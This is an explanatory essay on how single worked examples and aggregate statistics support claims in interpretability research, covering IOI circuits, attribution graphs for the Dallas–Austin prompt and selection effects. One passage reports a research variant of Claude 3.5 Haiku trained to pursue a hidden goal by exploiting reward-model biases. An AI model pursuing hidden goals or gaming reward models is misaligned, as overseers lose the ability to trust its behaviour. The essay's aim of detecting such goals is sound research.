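# Single worked examples and aggregate statistics as evidence in interpretability

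## Examples, datasets and the claims they support

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Training a language model, for example, adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure the weights carry out. They use two kinds of evidence. A worked example, or case, is one input whose internal processing researchers trace and usually test by intervention. An aggregate statistic is a number computed over many inputs, such as an accuracy or a mean effect.

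Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) presents an attribution graph for this example, which is a diagram of the features and connections that led to one output on one prompt. The graph contains 42 features, which a second language model sorted into labelled groups. One group stands for Texas, a word that does not appear in the prompt. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an aggregate statistic over 100,000 sentences generated for the study, each containing two names. OpenAI's GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

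The diagram shows a possible route from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, but not whether the model takes a similar route for Chicago. The percentage measures how often the model is right across many sentences, but not how it gets any of them right. Problems arise when people use the diagram to support claims about Chicago, or the percentage to support claims about mechanism.

### Inside the model

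A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token. To compute the logits, the model first computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers study activations to learn what the model did with a particular sentence, because activations change with every input while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

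GPT-2 small has 12 layers. At each token position it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has 12 attention heads (144 in total), which move information between positions. A head gives a weight to each token so far and copies information mostly from the tokens with the highest weights; researchers say it "attends" to those tokens. After the attention heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately.

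Single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025), so researchers speak of features instead. A feature is a direction or learned unit inside a model that responds to a recognizable property of the input, such as a mention of Texas. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, with only a few nonzero entries at a time. One widely used version for GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 24,576. A person, or now more often another language model, then reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and names the entry.

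A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. The claim is part of the definition because proposing a circuit and showing that it produces the behaviour are separate steps.

### Probing, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They run the model on labelled inputs, store the activations, fit the classifier to one part of the data and score it on the rest. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this with 300 sentences to test whether a probe could predict from GPT-2 small's activations, before the model answered, that the answer would be wrong. The probe largely succeeded, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Such a result shows that the information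 is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues count this as one of the two main weaknesses of probes, along with their dependence on carefully chosen labelled data.

Ablation tests whether the model uses a component. The researcher overwrites the component's activation to remove its contribution, then checks how the output changes. Wang and colleagues found that overwriting with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. They used the mean over a set of similar sentences instead. This mean ablation removes whatever varies across those sentences, such as which name a head passes on, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that the head passes on a name at all. Resample ablation uses the component's activation from a single other input.

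Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input and measures the change in output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) sets the procedure out as three runs, which an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, makes concrete:

1. Clean run: the model reads "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome", and the researcher stores its activations.
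2. Corrupted run: the model reads "The Louvre is in" and favours "Paris".
3. Patched run: the model reads the Louvre sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored value from the Colosseum sentence.

If the output now shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carried information about the landmark. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the experiment cannot locate the components that detect that the text is English or that the answer should be a place.

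Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this is a different experiment. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to recover the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean activation is necessary. If a model needs two components together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one has no effect, so a researcher who only corrupts components one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

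### The indirect object identification task

Much of what researchers know about circuits in language models comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task, generated their sentences with a program that filled 15 templates with different names, places and objects. The task suits research well because the right answer is a single token, the sentence supplies an obvious wrong answer, and the simple rule of outputting the name that occurs only once solves it.

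The usual measure of success is logit difference, the model's score for the correct next word minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). A positive value means the model ranks Mary above John. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over the 100,000 sentences. Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, a difference of 3.56 on a given sentence makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The subtraction also cancels the effect of components that merely raise the score of every name, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than raw probability.

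Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They used the same templates with three unrelated names as corrupted inputs, so that no name occurred twice and the sentence had no single correct completion. They found a circuit of 26 heads, with three main groups. Duplicate token heads detect that John has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) pass this on and steer later heads away from John. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

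To check a circuit of this kind, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if this leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. In practice some behaviour always goes missing, so faithfulness becomes a matter of degree. The IOI circuit alone fell 0.46 short of the full model's mean logit difference, so it retained 3.10 of 3.56, or 87%. Later work mostly uses a normalized version, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopt in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods:

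faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the mean logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the full model, though scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1. The IOI figures would give (3.10 − 0) / (3.56 − 0) = 0.87 if the empty circuit's mean logit difference were 0, and 2.10 / 2.56 = 0.82 if it were 1.00. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the empty circuit and obtained a score of 0.956 for the published heads on their own sentences, but the same circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the model's wrong answers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the score also depends on the details of the ablation.

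Faithfulness is an aggregate statistic, and most of the evidence for the circuit itself is also aggregate. The main experiments behind the arrows in the published diagram measured mean changes in logit difference over many sentences, although the diagram looks like a worked example, with information flowing between Mary and John in one sentence.

### Which sentences, and what the researcher did to them

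A task such as IOI has no formal definition apart from its dataset. As Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) put it in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers operationalize a concept they have in mind through a list of inputs and answers. Whoever writes the list therefore chooses the population over which every average is taken.

GPT-2 small's measured accuracy on indirect object identification (IOI) depends heavily on the choice of test sentences. Wang and colleagues' original study reported 99.3%, while Mueller and colleagues report 92% and Moghadasi and Ghaderi 79.7%. Some of the gap comes from scoring, because the original study only compared the two names, while the later ones required the model to produce the right name outright. But the sentences matter too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi drew the object that changes hands from a list of eight. The model failed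 on 42 of 45 sentences when the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 with the other seven objects. At those rates, accuracy would be 92.5% on a dataset without keys and about 50% on one with keys in half the sentences. This effect came to light only during the analysis, whereas Wang and colleagues varied their sentences deliberately. They inserted a remark that mentioned the indirect object a second time, so that both names occurred twice, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%.

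The choice of corrupted prompts also affects what patching measures. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the researcher replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. A patching result is evidence about behaviour only on the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

Whether researchers intervened is a separate matter from how many inputs they used, because a strong correlation over many inputs can still be an unreliable guide to cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched all 24,576 features over 300 inputs for those that distinguished failures from successes. The strongest had a mean activation of 10.28 on failed sentences and 0.18 on successful ones, and its label concerned cryptographic keys. This suggested that the word "keys" activates an encryption feature, which then causes the wrong answer. If so,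 accuracy should have recovered when they ablated the feature on the 45 sentences with "keys", but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

Some single cases have been tested by intervention and others have not. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also drew a diagram of the Dallas sentence in Gemma-2 2B. Their method calculates which earlier contributions each head's attention depended on, using a single ordinary run of the model without patching. Patel and colleagues intervened on 100 questions of the Dallas type. Suppressing the features for the intermediate state or country lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling those features' strength raised it. Without such a test, a diagram is still useful as a hypothesis about the case.

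### Four claims about a mechanism

Researchers easily shift between claiming that a mechanism exists, that it is common, that it is the only one for the task, and that the method used to find it is reliable. Sharkey and colleagues regret that interpretability researchers have so often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another is an easy way to make that mistake.

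An existence claim is a claim that a mechanism operates on at least one input. One worked example can establish such a claim if researchers intervened on the model. Suppose a model completes a prompt with "Austin". If suppressing its Texas features makes "Austin" less probable, and suppressing comparable unrelated features does not, then the model used an intermediate step on that prompt, even if it doesn't on others.

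A prevalence claim concerns how often a mechanism operates in a stated population of inputs. Supporting one requires choosing a sample without regard to how the cases will turn out, then counting the cases in which the mechanism operates. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 two-step questions, half about US states and half about countries, and the graphs for 99 of them contained features for the intermediate step. This is good evidence about questions of this pattern in Gemma-2 2B, but little evidence about two-step reasoning in general. The researchers also made graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model pick out ten, and printed the two they found interesting, so those two provide no basis for estimating a frequency.

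The claim that a mechanism is the only one is harder to support, because evidence for one mechanism is not evidence against a second. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, copied it instead. In response, they tested the circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the damage. Random removals did similar damage to both, but a search for the worst case found removals after which the circuit and model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing something important.

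Inspecting circuits is not enough to show whether a model uses one mechanism or several for a task. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts one at a time and found that GPT-2 small's circuits fall into distinct clusters according to the order of the names, which suggests that the model uses several mechanisms for this task. By contrast, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task that differed in their connections yet appeared to perform the same computation. To claim that a mechanism is unique, researchers therefore have to look for alternatives by disabling the known mechanism and seeing what remains. They also need transfer tests, which check whether a circuit found on one group of inputs remains faithful on another.

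Evidence that a tool is reliable has to come from many uses of it, preferably including some where the answer is known beforehand. One correct discovery does not show how often the same method produces an equally convincing diagram of something that is not there. Mueller and colleagues therefore included a model they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, and scored methods on how well they recovered the circuit's connections. For ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, they compared faithfulness across ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that the result would reflect the method more than any one circuit.

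A single percentage can mix a claim about the model with a claim about the tool. Patel and colleagues report in their abstract that their automatic labelling found the intermediate step for 97 of 100 questions. When they examined the graphs for the other three by hand, they found the relevant features in two. The model therefore had features for the intermediate step on 99 of the 100 questions, and the tool found them in 97 of those 99.

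## What a single worked example can establish

A team at Anthropic used the Dallas sentence to introduce a method for tracing larger models before Patel and colleagues and Franco and colleagues traced it in Gemma-2 2B. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku completed it with "Austin", at 98% probability. The model could have reached the answer by way of Texas or memorized it from a similar sentence in its training data. The researchers had to look inside the model to find out which, because both would produce the same output.

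### Building the diagram

The researchers traced features rather than single neurons. They trained an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP blocks from 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret but less accurate. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

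For a single prompt, the researchers can remove the inaccuracy by adding a correction, called an error node, wherever the features don't match Haiku's computation, and by holding the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier tokens) at the values Haiku produced. The corrected model then gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or learn from the corrected model why a head attended where it did.

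With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection. The researchers calculate these effects and draw them as arrows leading towards "Austin". Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

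They then label the remaining features and group those that seem to do the same job on this prompt. Several features responded to the word "capital", and one of them also responded to its equivalents in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. A feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas went into a group called "say Austin", because its main effect here was to raise the score of that word. Another, which responds to Texan law and government, went into the "Texas" group, although the prompt has nothing to do with law. These judgements can be wrong. Even in simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature detected sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

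In the finished diagram, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, with some contribution from "state", and "capital" activates "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". The shortcut is another arrow, which runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

### Testing it on the real model

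The diagram describes the replacement model, so for Haiku itself it is only a hypothesis. It does make predictions, though. Suppressing "Dallas" should weaken "Texas" but leave "say a capital" alone, and suppressing "capital" should do the opposite. The researchers settled their labels and groups before measuring any of this. They then set each group in turn to −2 times its original activation in Haiku. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give these results:

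| Group suppressed | Most probable completions afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | "Austin" 98% |
| "Dallas" | "Albany" 34%, "Sacramento" 33% |
| "Texas" | nothing above 11%; "located" 8%, "Austin" 6% |
| "capital" | "Texas" 66% |
| "say a capital" | "Texas" 76% |
| "state" | "Austin" 91% |

Without "Dallas", Haiku still named a state capital, but the wrong one. Without "capital", it still gave an answer related to Texas, but not the state's capital. One would expect both results if the model works out the state and the kind of answer separately and then combines them.

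In a more demanding experiment, the researchers traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching diagram, with California features in place of the Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones at a strength of +2. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. A memorized link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Substituting Georgia features produced "Atlanta" (78%). Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", but only at a strength of +8.

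In the earlier experiment, Haiku stopped naming capitals once the researchers suppressed the "capital" group. This is evidence against the possibility that California features might simply promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. A better test would have been to inject the California features into a prompt that asks for something else, such as a state's largest city.

The strength of the interventions is a more serious difficulty. A feature's activation is normally zero or positive, so setting it to −2 times its original value puts the model in a state it does not reach on ordinary text. This may push against "Austin" as well as remove support for it. The fall from 98% to 6% therefore cannot show how much of the answer normally comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the non-state features needed more force because they fit less naturally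 into the circuit. Pushing any place's features hard enough may also bring out its capital, by a route the model would not otherwise take.

The researchers also had some freedom in how they ran the tests. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they describe this kind of validation as "very coarse". The procedure also holds the earlier layers at their altered values, so some of the agreement between diagram and experiment is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, which the procedure does not guarantee.

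There is good evidence that Haiku represents Texas on this prompt and uses that representation to reach "Austin", alongside a shortcut whose importance is unknown. The evidence doesn't show how much of the computation the error nodes and fixed attention patterns leave unexplained.

### What follows for other prompts

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs". One prompt on which a mechanism operates proves that the mechanism exists, but not that it operates on every prompt. A claim that it operates on every prompt is refuted by a single exception, though the mechanism may still operate on other prompts.

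Ameisen and colleagues used counterexamples to show the limits of their own method. They gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Simpler models are known to do so because "Aunt" came before it. This kind of matching happens in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. One such prompt refutes the claim that attribution graphs always reveal the important step. The researchers also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so no feature in that transcoder represents saying "during" in general.

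Both of these are counterexamples to claims about the tool. A counterexample to a claim about the model is harder to find, because it requires showing that a mechanism is absent. If the Dallas graph had contained no Texas features, the reason could have been that Haiku skipped the intermediate step or that the transcoder lacked a feature for it. Suppressing a component and seeing no effect does not prove that the component is unused either, because other components can take over, as the backup heads do in the indirect object identification circuit.

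Lindsey and colleagues ran ten interventions on the Dallas prompt, five suppressions and five swaps. That is a respectable number of experiments for a claim about that prompt, but it counts as only one observation for a claim about prevalence. Suppose Haiku uses an intermediate step on 90% of two-step questions according to one theory, and on 30% according to another. Finding the step on a randomly chosen question is three times as probable under the first theory as under the second (0.9 / 0.3). More interventions on the same question can make researchers more certain that the step is there, but they cannot raise the ratio above three. Finding the step on a second random question raises it to nine.

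The Oakland prompt is a second case of a sort, but the researchers used it mainly as a source of features, and it is nearly the same sentence as the first prompt. Lindsey and colleagues write in their introduction that Haiku "routinely" uses intermediate steps, but a handful of chosen examples cannot support a claim about prevalence. Elsewhere they are more careful and say only that they suspect similar mechanisms beyond their examples. They also cite earlier work on other models that found two-step recall in some cases and not in others.

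### Weighing the evidence within a case

Political scientists often have to explain a single event, such as why a government did not use nuclear weapons in a particular crisis, and they cannot run it again. Their method for this is process tracing, which Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in the light of the investigator's hypotheses. He sorts the evidence into four kinds of test:

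- A hoop test is one that a true hypothesis should pass. Failing it is very damaging, but passing it proves little. A murder suspect must have been in town that night, but so were many other people.
- A smoking-gun test works the other way round. Passing it is strong confirmation, while failing it does only modest harm, since most murderers are not found holding the gun.
- A doubly decisive test is strong in both directions.
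- A straw-in-the-wind test is weak in both.

Collier warned against taking these categories rigidly, and Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, replaced them with degrees. What matters is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem then gives the new confidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

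In Bennett's example of a smoking gun, a researcher starts 40% confident in an explanation. The evidence has a 20% chance of being found if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Finding the evidence raises the researcher's confidence to 73%, while failing to find it lowers that confidence only to 36%.

The same arithmetic applies to the hypothesis that Haiku reached "Austin" by way of Texas. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the starting confidence is again 40%.

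| Result | Probability if the Texas step is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing Texas makes "Austin" less probable | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 56% |
| Swapping in California gives "Sacramento" | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 96% |
| Swapping in Georgia then gives "Atlanta" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 97% |

The suppression is a hoop test. Passing it adds little, because strong interference with many groups of features might disturb the answer, but if "Austin" had stayed just as probable, confidence would have dropped to 6%. The California swap is a smoking-gun test. It could easily have failed even with a real Texas step, for instance because the researchers had missed some of the California features, so a failure would only have lowered confidence from 56% to 44%. Success is stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why the model would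 output "Sacramento" in particular if it made no use of the state.

The Georgia swap adds almost no evidence, because whatever made the California swap work, whether a good reason or a bad one, would probably make this one work too. Bennett points out more generally that evidence wholly determined by other evidence can't change anyone's mind any further. A different kind of test, such as the injection into a question about largest cities, would add more than a sixth swap.

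The method's weak point is the source of its probabilities. Bennett notes that doctors can take theirs from many earlier patients, while social scientists often have to guess. Zaks (2022) worked through what was meant to be the simplest possible example, the evidence in a murder, and found so many complications that she doubted whether the literature equips researchers to use the method. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, had taken a much more favourable view. Interpretability researchers are better placed than either side of that dispute because they can rerun a model as often as they like. They can swap in hundreds of unrelated groups of features and count how often a neat answer appears by chance, which gives a measured value for the column headed "if it is not".

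That count would be an aggregate statistic. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) describes process tracing as combining existing generalizations with observations from one case to draw conclusions about that case. Even a conclusion about a single prompt therefore depends on knowing how such experiments usually turn out.

### Critical cases

Researchers can learn more about other cases from a single case if they choose it well. Political scientists call a case critical if a theory is least likely to hold there. If the theory does hold, it will probably hold in easier cases. A theory that fails where it was most likely to hold is doubtful elsewhere too.

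Dallas could be an easy or a hard case for two-step reasoning, depending on what one thinks makes such reasoning likely. It seems easy if what matters is that the facts are familiar and the prompt nearly states the steps with the phrase "the state containing Dallas". In that case, finding the intermediate step is little evidence that the model would use one for obscure facts or vaguer questions. But Dallas and Austin presumably occur together very often in the training data, so the model had an unusually good opportunity to memorize the answer. If that makes Dallas a hard case, a model that still goes through Texas should be even more likely to reason in two steps about cities it has seldom seen next to their state capitals.

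Both arguments are reasonable, and the Dallas example cannot show which is right. To call a case critical, researchers need to know which cases are hard, and they can learn that only by comparing many. For instance, they could check whether the intermediate step is weaker for cities that appear more often with their state's capital in the training text.

### Finding what nobody thought to test

Lindsey and colleagues defend worked examples mainly as a way to discover mechanisms that researchers would not have thought to look for, rather than as proof. A probe can only find a property that someone has chosen to train it on. A probe or another simple tool may be enough to test a hypothesis, but Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the harder part, and that it will get harder as models become more capable.

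The best support for this comes from a variant of Haiku that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The variant exploited known biases in reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these biases. To their surprise, it was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 questions presented without the dialogue format. A researcher who had tested the feature only on recipes would have found it active there and missed the more important fact that it was tied to the variant's role as an assistant.

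Anthropic's summary of the research mentions other surprises. The team set out to show that Haiku does not plan its rhymes ahead, but found that it does. They also found that Haiku declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar people and topics suppress this refusal. Someone studying why models invent facts might easily have looked for a mechanism that causes the invention rather than for a failure to refuse.

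Studying a single example can also save time. Testing hypotheses one at a time is slow if each needs its own dataset and experiment, and most will be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when their method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing that understanding takes longer.

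Lindsey and colleagues say they would not have guessed these mechanisms without the graphs, but they call this judgment subjective because they neither preregistered hypotheses nor ran a blinded comparison. To preregister, they would have written down in advance which mechanisms they expected on each prompt. Without such a record, hindsight can distort the judgment in either direction. A mechanism may look obvious once someone has explained it, and a team that has spent months on a new tool may overestimate how much it needed the tool. For a blinded comparison, they could have asked other interpretability researchers, who had not seen the graphs, which mechanisms they would test on the same prompts, and counted how many of the published mechanisms those researchers listed.

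## How the choice of examples misleads

Interpretability papers normally show prompts on which the analysis worked, and seldom report how many others the researchers tried. The examples shown are therefore not a random sample of those examined, which creates a selection effect. This does little harm to a well-tested claim about one prompt, but it can invalidate a claim about how common a mechanism is.

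### One success out of how many attempts

Suppose a mechanism operates on 5% of prompts, and researchers trace 40 prompts chosen at random. The chance that at least one shows the mechanism is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If the mechanism operates on 50% of prompts, at least one success is practically certain. The researchers will probably have a success to publish in either case, so publishing one favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15. A reader who thought the two rates equally probable should now give the higher one a probability of about 53%.

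One success on a randomly drawn prompt is much stronger evidence. It has a probability of 50% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower, a ratio of 10, which moves the same reader to 91%. The ratio falls quickly as the number of unreported attempts grows:

| Prompts tried, one success shown | Chance of a success at a 5% rate | Chance at a 50% rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
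| 5 | 23% | 97% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 87% | almost 100% | 1.15 |

Showing more successes helps less than one might expect. At a 5% success rate, 40 attempts yield three or more successes 32% of the time. At a 50% rate they almost always do, so three hand-picked successes are only about three times as likely at the higher rate, well below the ratio for one success drawn at random. Reporting the failures helps far more. Exactly two successes in 40 attempts has a probability of 28% at a 5% rate and less than one in a billion at a 50% rate. Even then, the count describes only the kind of prompt the researchers tried, unless they sampled at random from the population they want to describe.

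Selection can also weaken an existence claim if the test sometimes gives a false positive. In the previous section's illustration, each attempt had a 2% chance of giving a neat "Sacramento" if the model made no use of the state. Over 40 prompts, the chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%. A researcher who tests every prompt and picks the best result therefore needs a further test on the chosen prompt, one whose result played no part in the choice.

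Researchers can choose misleading examples without being dishonest. They have nothing to write up about a diagram they can't make sense of, and a reader would learn little from 30 unreadable ones.

### Tasks, prompts and features

Selection begins with the choice of task. Researchers like indirect object identification partly because one simple rule solves it, but such a task may also have an unusually tidy mechanism. Researchers who mostly study tasks like this could conclude that models' mechanisms are generally tidier than they are.

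The wording of the prompt is another choice. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they wrote "calc: 36+59=" rather than "36+59=", because an 18-layer model they were also studying did much better with the prefix. There is little point in tracing a sum the model can't do, but using the prefix means the result applies to sums that follow "calc:".

Selecting examples doesn't always make a result look better. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often their replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model. They sampled ordinary text at random, then kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two models agreed on 50% of these. Excluding the easy tokens probably lowered this figure, but excluding the original model's mistakes may have raised it.

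Features and neurons offer far more room for selection than prompts do, because there are so many of them. If one irrelevant feature in a thousand looked convincing by luck, a search of 24,576 features, like Moghadasi and Ghaderi's, would turn up about 25 such features. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they report only the neurons that responded well to their stimuli.

A unit's striking response also does not show that the model depends on that unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in a network trained to predict text. Its activity tracked whether a passage was positive or negative, which made it an attractive example. When other researchers ablated it, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed.

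### Labels taken from the strongest examples

The strongly activating texts that researchers use to name a neuron or feature are a small, extreme sample from whichever dataset the researchers happened to search.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly the choice of dataset can mislead. The researchers studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found the sentences that activated it most in several datasets. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In a sample of novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had searched only one of these datasets would have had a clear and confident but misleading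 answer about what the neuron responds to.

To find out how general the effect was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the ten had something in common. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), and the control sets contained sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether it was a control.

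| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's top sentences | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction's top sentences | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were therefore mostly real, in that the top sentences did resemble one another. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, and random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. So a persuasive list of top sentences is poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

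Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT represents sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters, and the sentences that lie furthest in any direction often come from a single cluster. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so searching a different dataset leads to a different cluster. Differences between annotators also contributed, as one found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

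The neurons did carry some meaning, however. Within a single dataset, a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose in 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs tested, against 1.7% expected by chance. The trend was steady in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce. Some directions do have a meaning that holds across datasets, but most trends seen in one dataset do not carry over to the other three.

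These percentages come from the last layer of one old model. Researchers now mostly label features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which they designed to be easier to interpret than neurons, but a dataset can still mislead them. In the Haiku variant with a hidden goal, Lindsey and colleagues found that in ordinary training text the feature for reward-model biases was active almost only in passages about those biases or about the fictional study that described them. A label based on that text would have described the passages accurately, but would have left out that the feature was also active in dialogues on any subject.

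Top examples can also mislead within one dataset, because a feature may respond to different things at different strengths. Ameisen and colleagues note that small activations are "often polysemantic", meaning they occur for several unrelated reasons. In a worked example, researchers may label a feature using texts where it is strongly active, then apply that label to a prompt where it is only weakly active. Ameisen and colleagues' diagram for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has a box labelled "Michael Jordan", which includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. They included it deliberately, because its response to the name was what mattered on this prompt. That is reasonable, but the label describes the feature's supposed role in this diagram and would be a poor guide to what the feature does elsewhere.

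A fairer test of a label would use texts drawn at random from the whole range of activations, including zero. Someone who had seen only the label would guess which texts activate the feature and how strongly. If the guesses were good for the strongest tenth of activations and no better than chance for the rest, the label would be reliable only on prompts where the feature is strongly active.

Some researchers generate an ideal input instead of looking for one among existing inputs, but the input that produces the strongest response may not resemble the usual ones. Leavitt and Morcos describe Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise, which look like television static. A program that generates the "optimal" image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square.

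### Readable graphs and simplified figures

Researchers can choose a prompt and label its features and still be unable to read the resulting graph. Lindsey and colleagues disclosed in 2025 that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. Most papers report less than this, and the disclosure keeps readers from assuming that the method usually works.

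The figure of a quarter is a success rate for the tool, so it doesn't show how common any mechanism is. A graph can be unreadable because the model did something complicated, because the transcoder lacked the right features, or because the important step took place in the attention patterns. It is also unclear what counts as a satisfying result or what kinds of prompt the researchers tried, and they say the figure is difficult to quantify.

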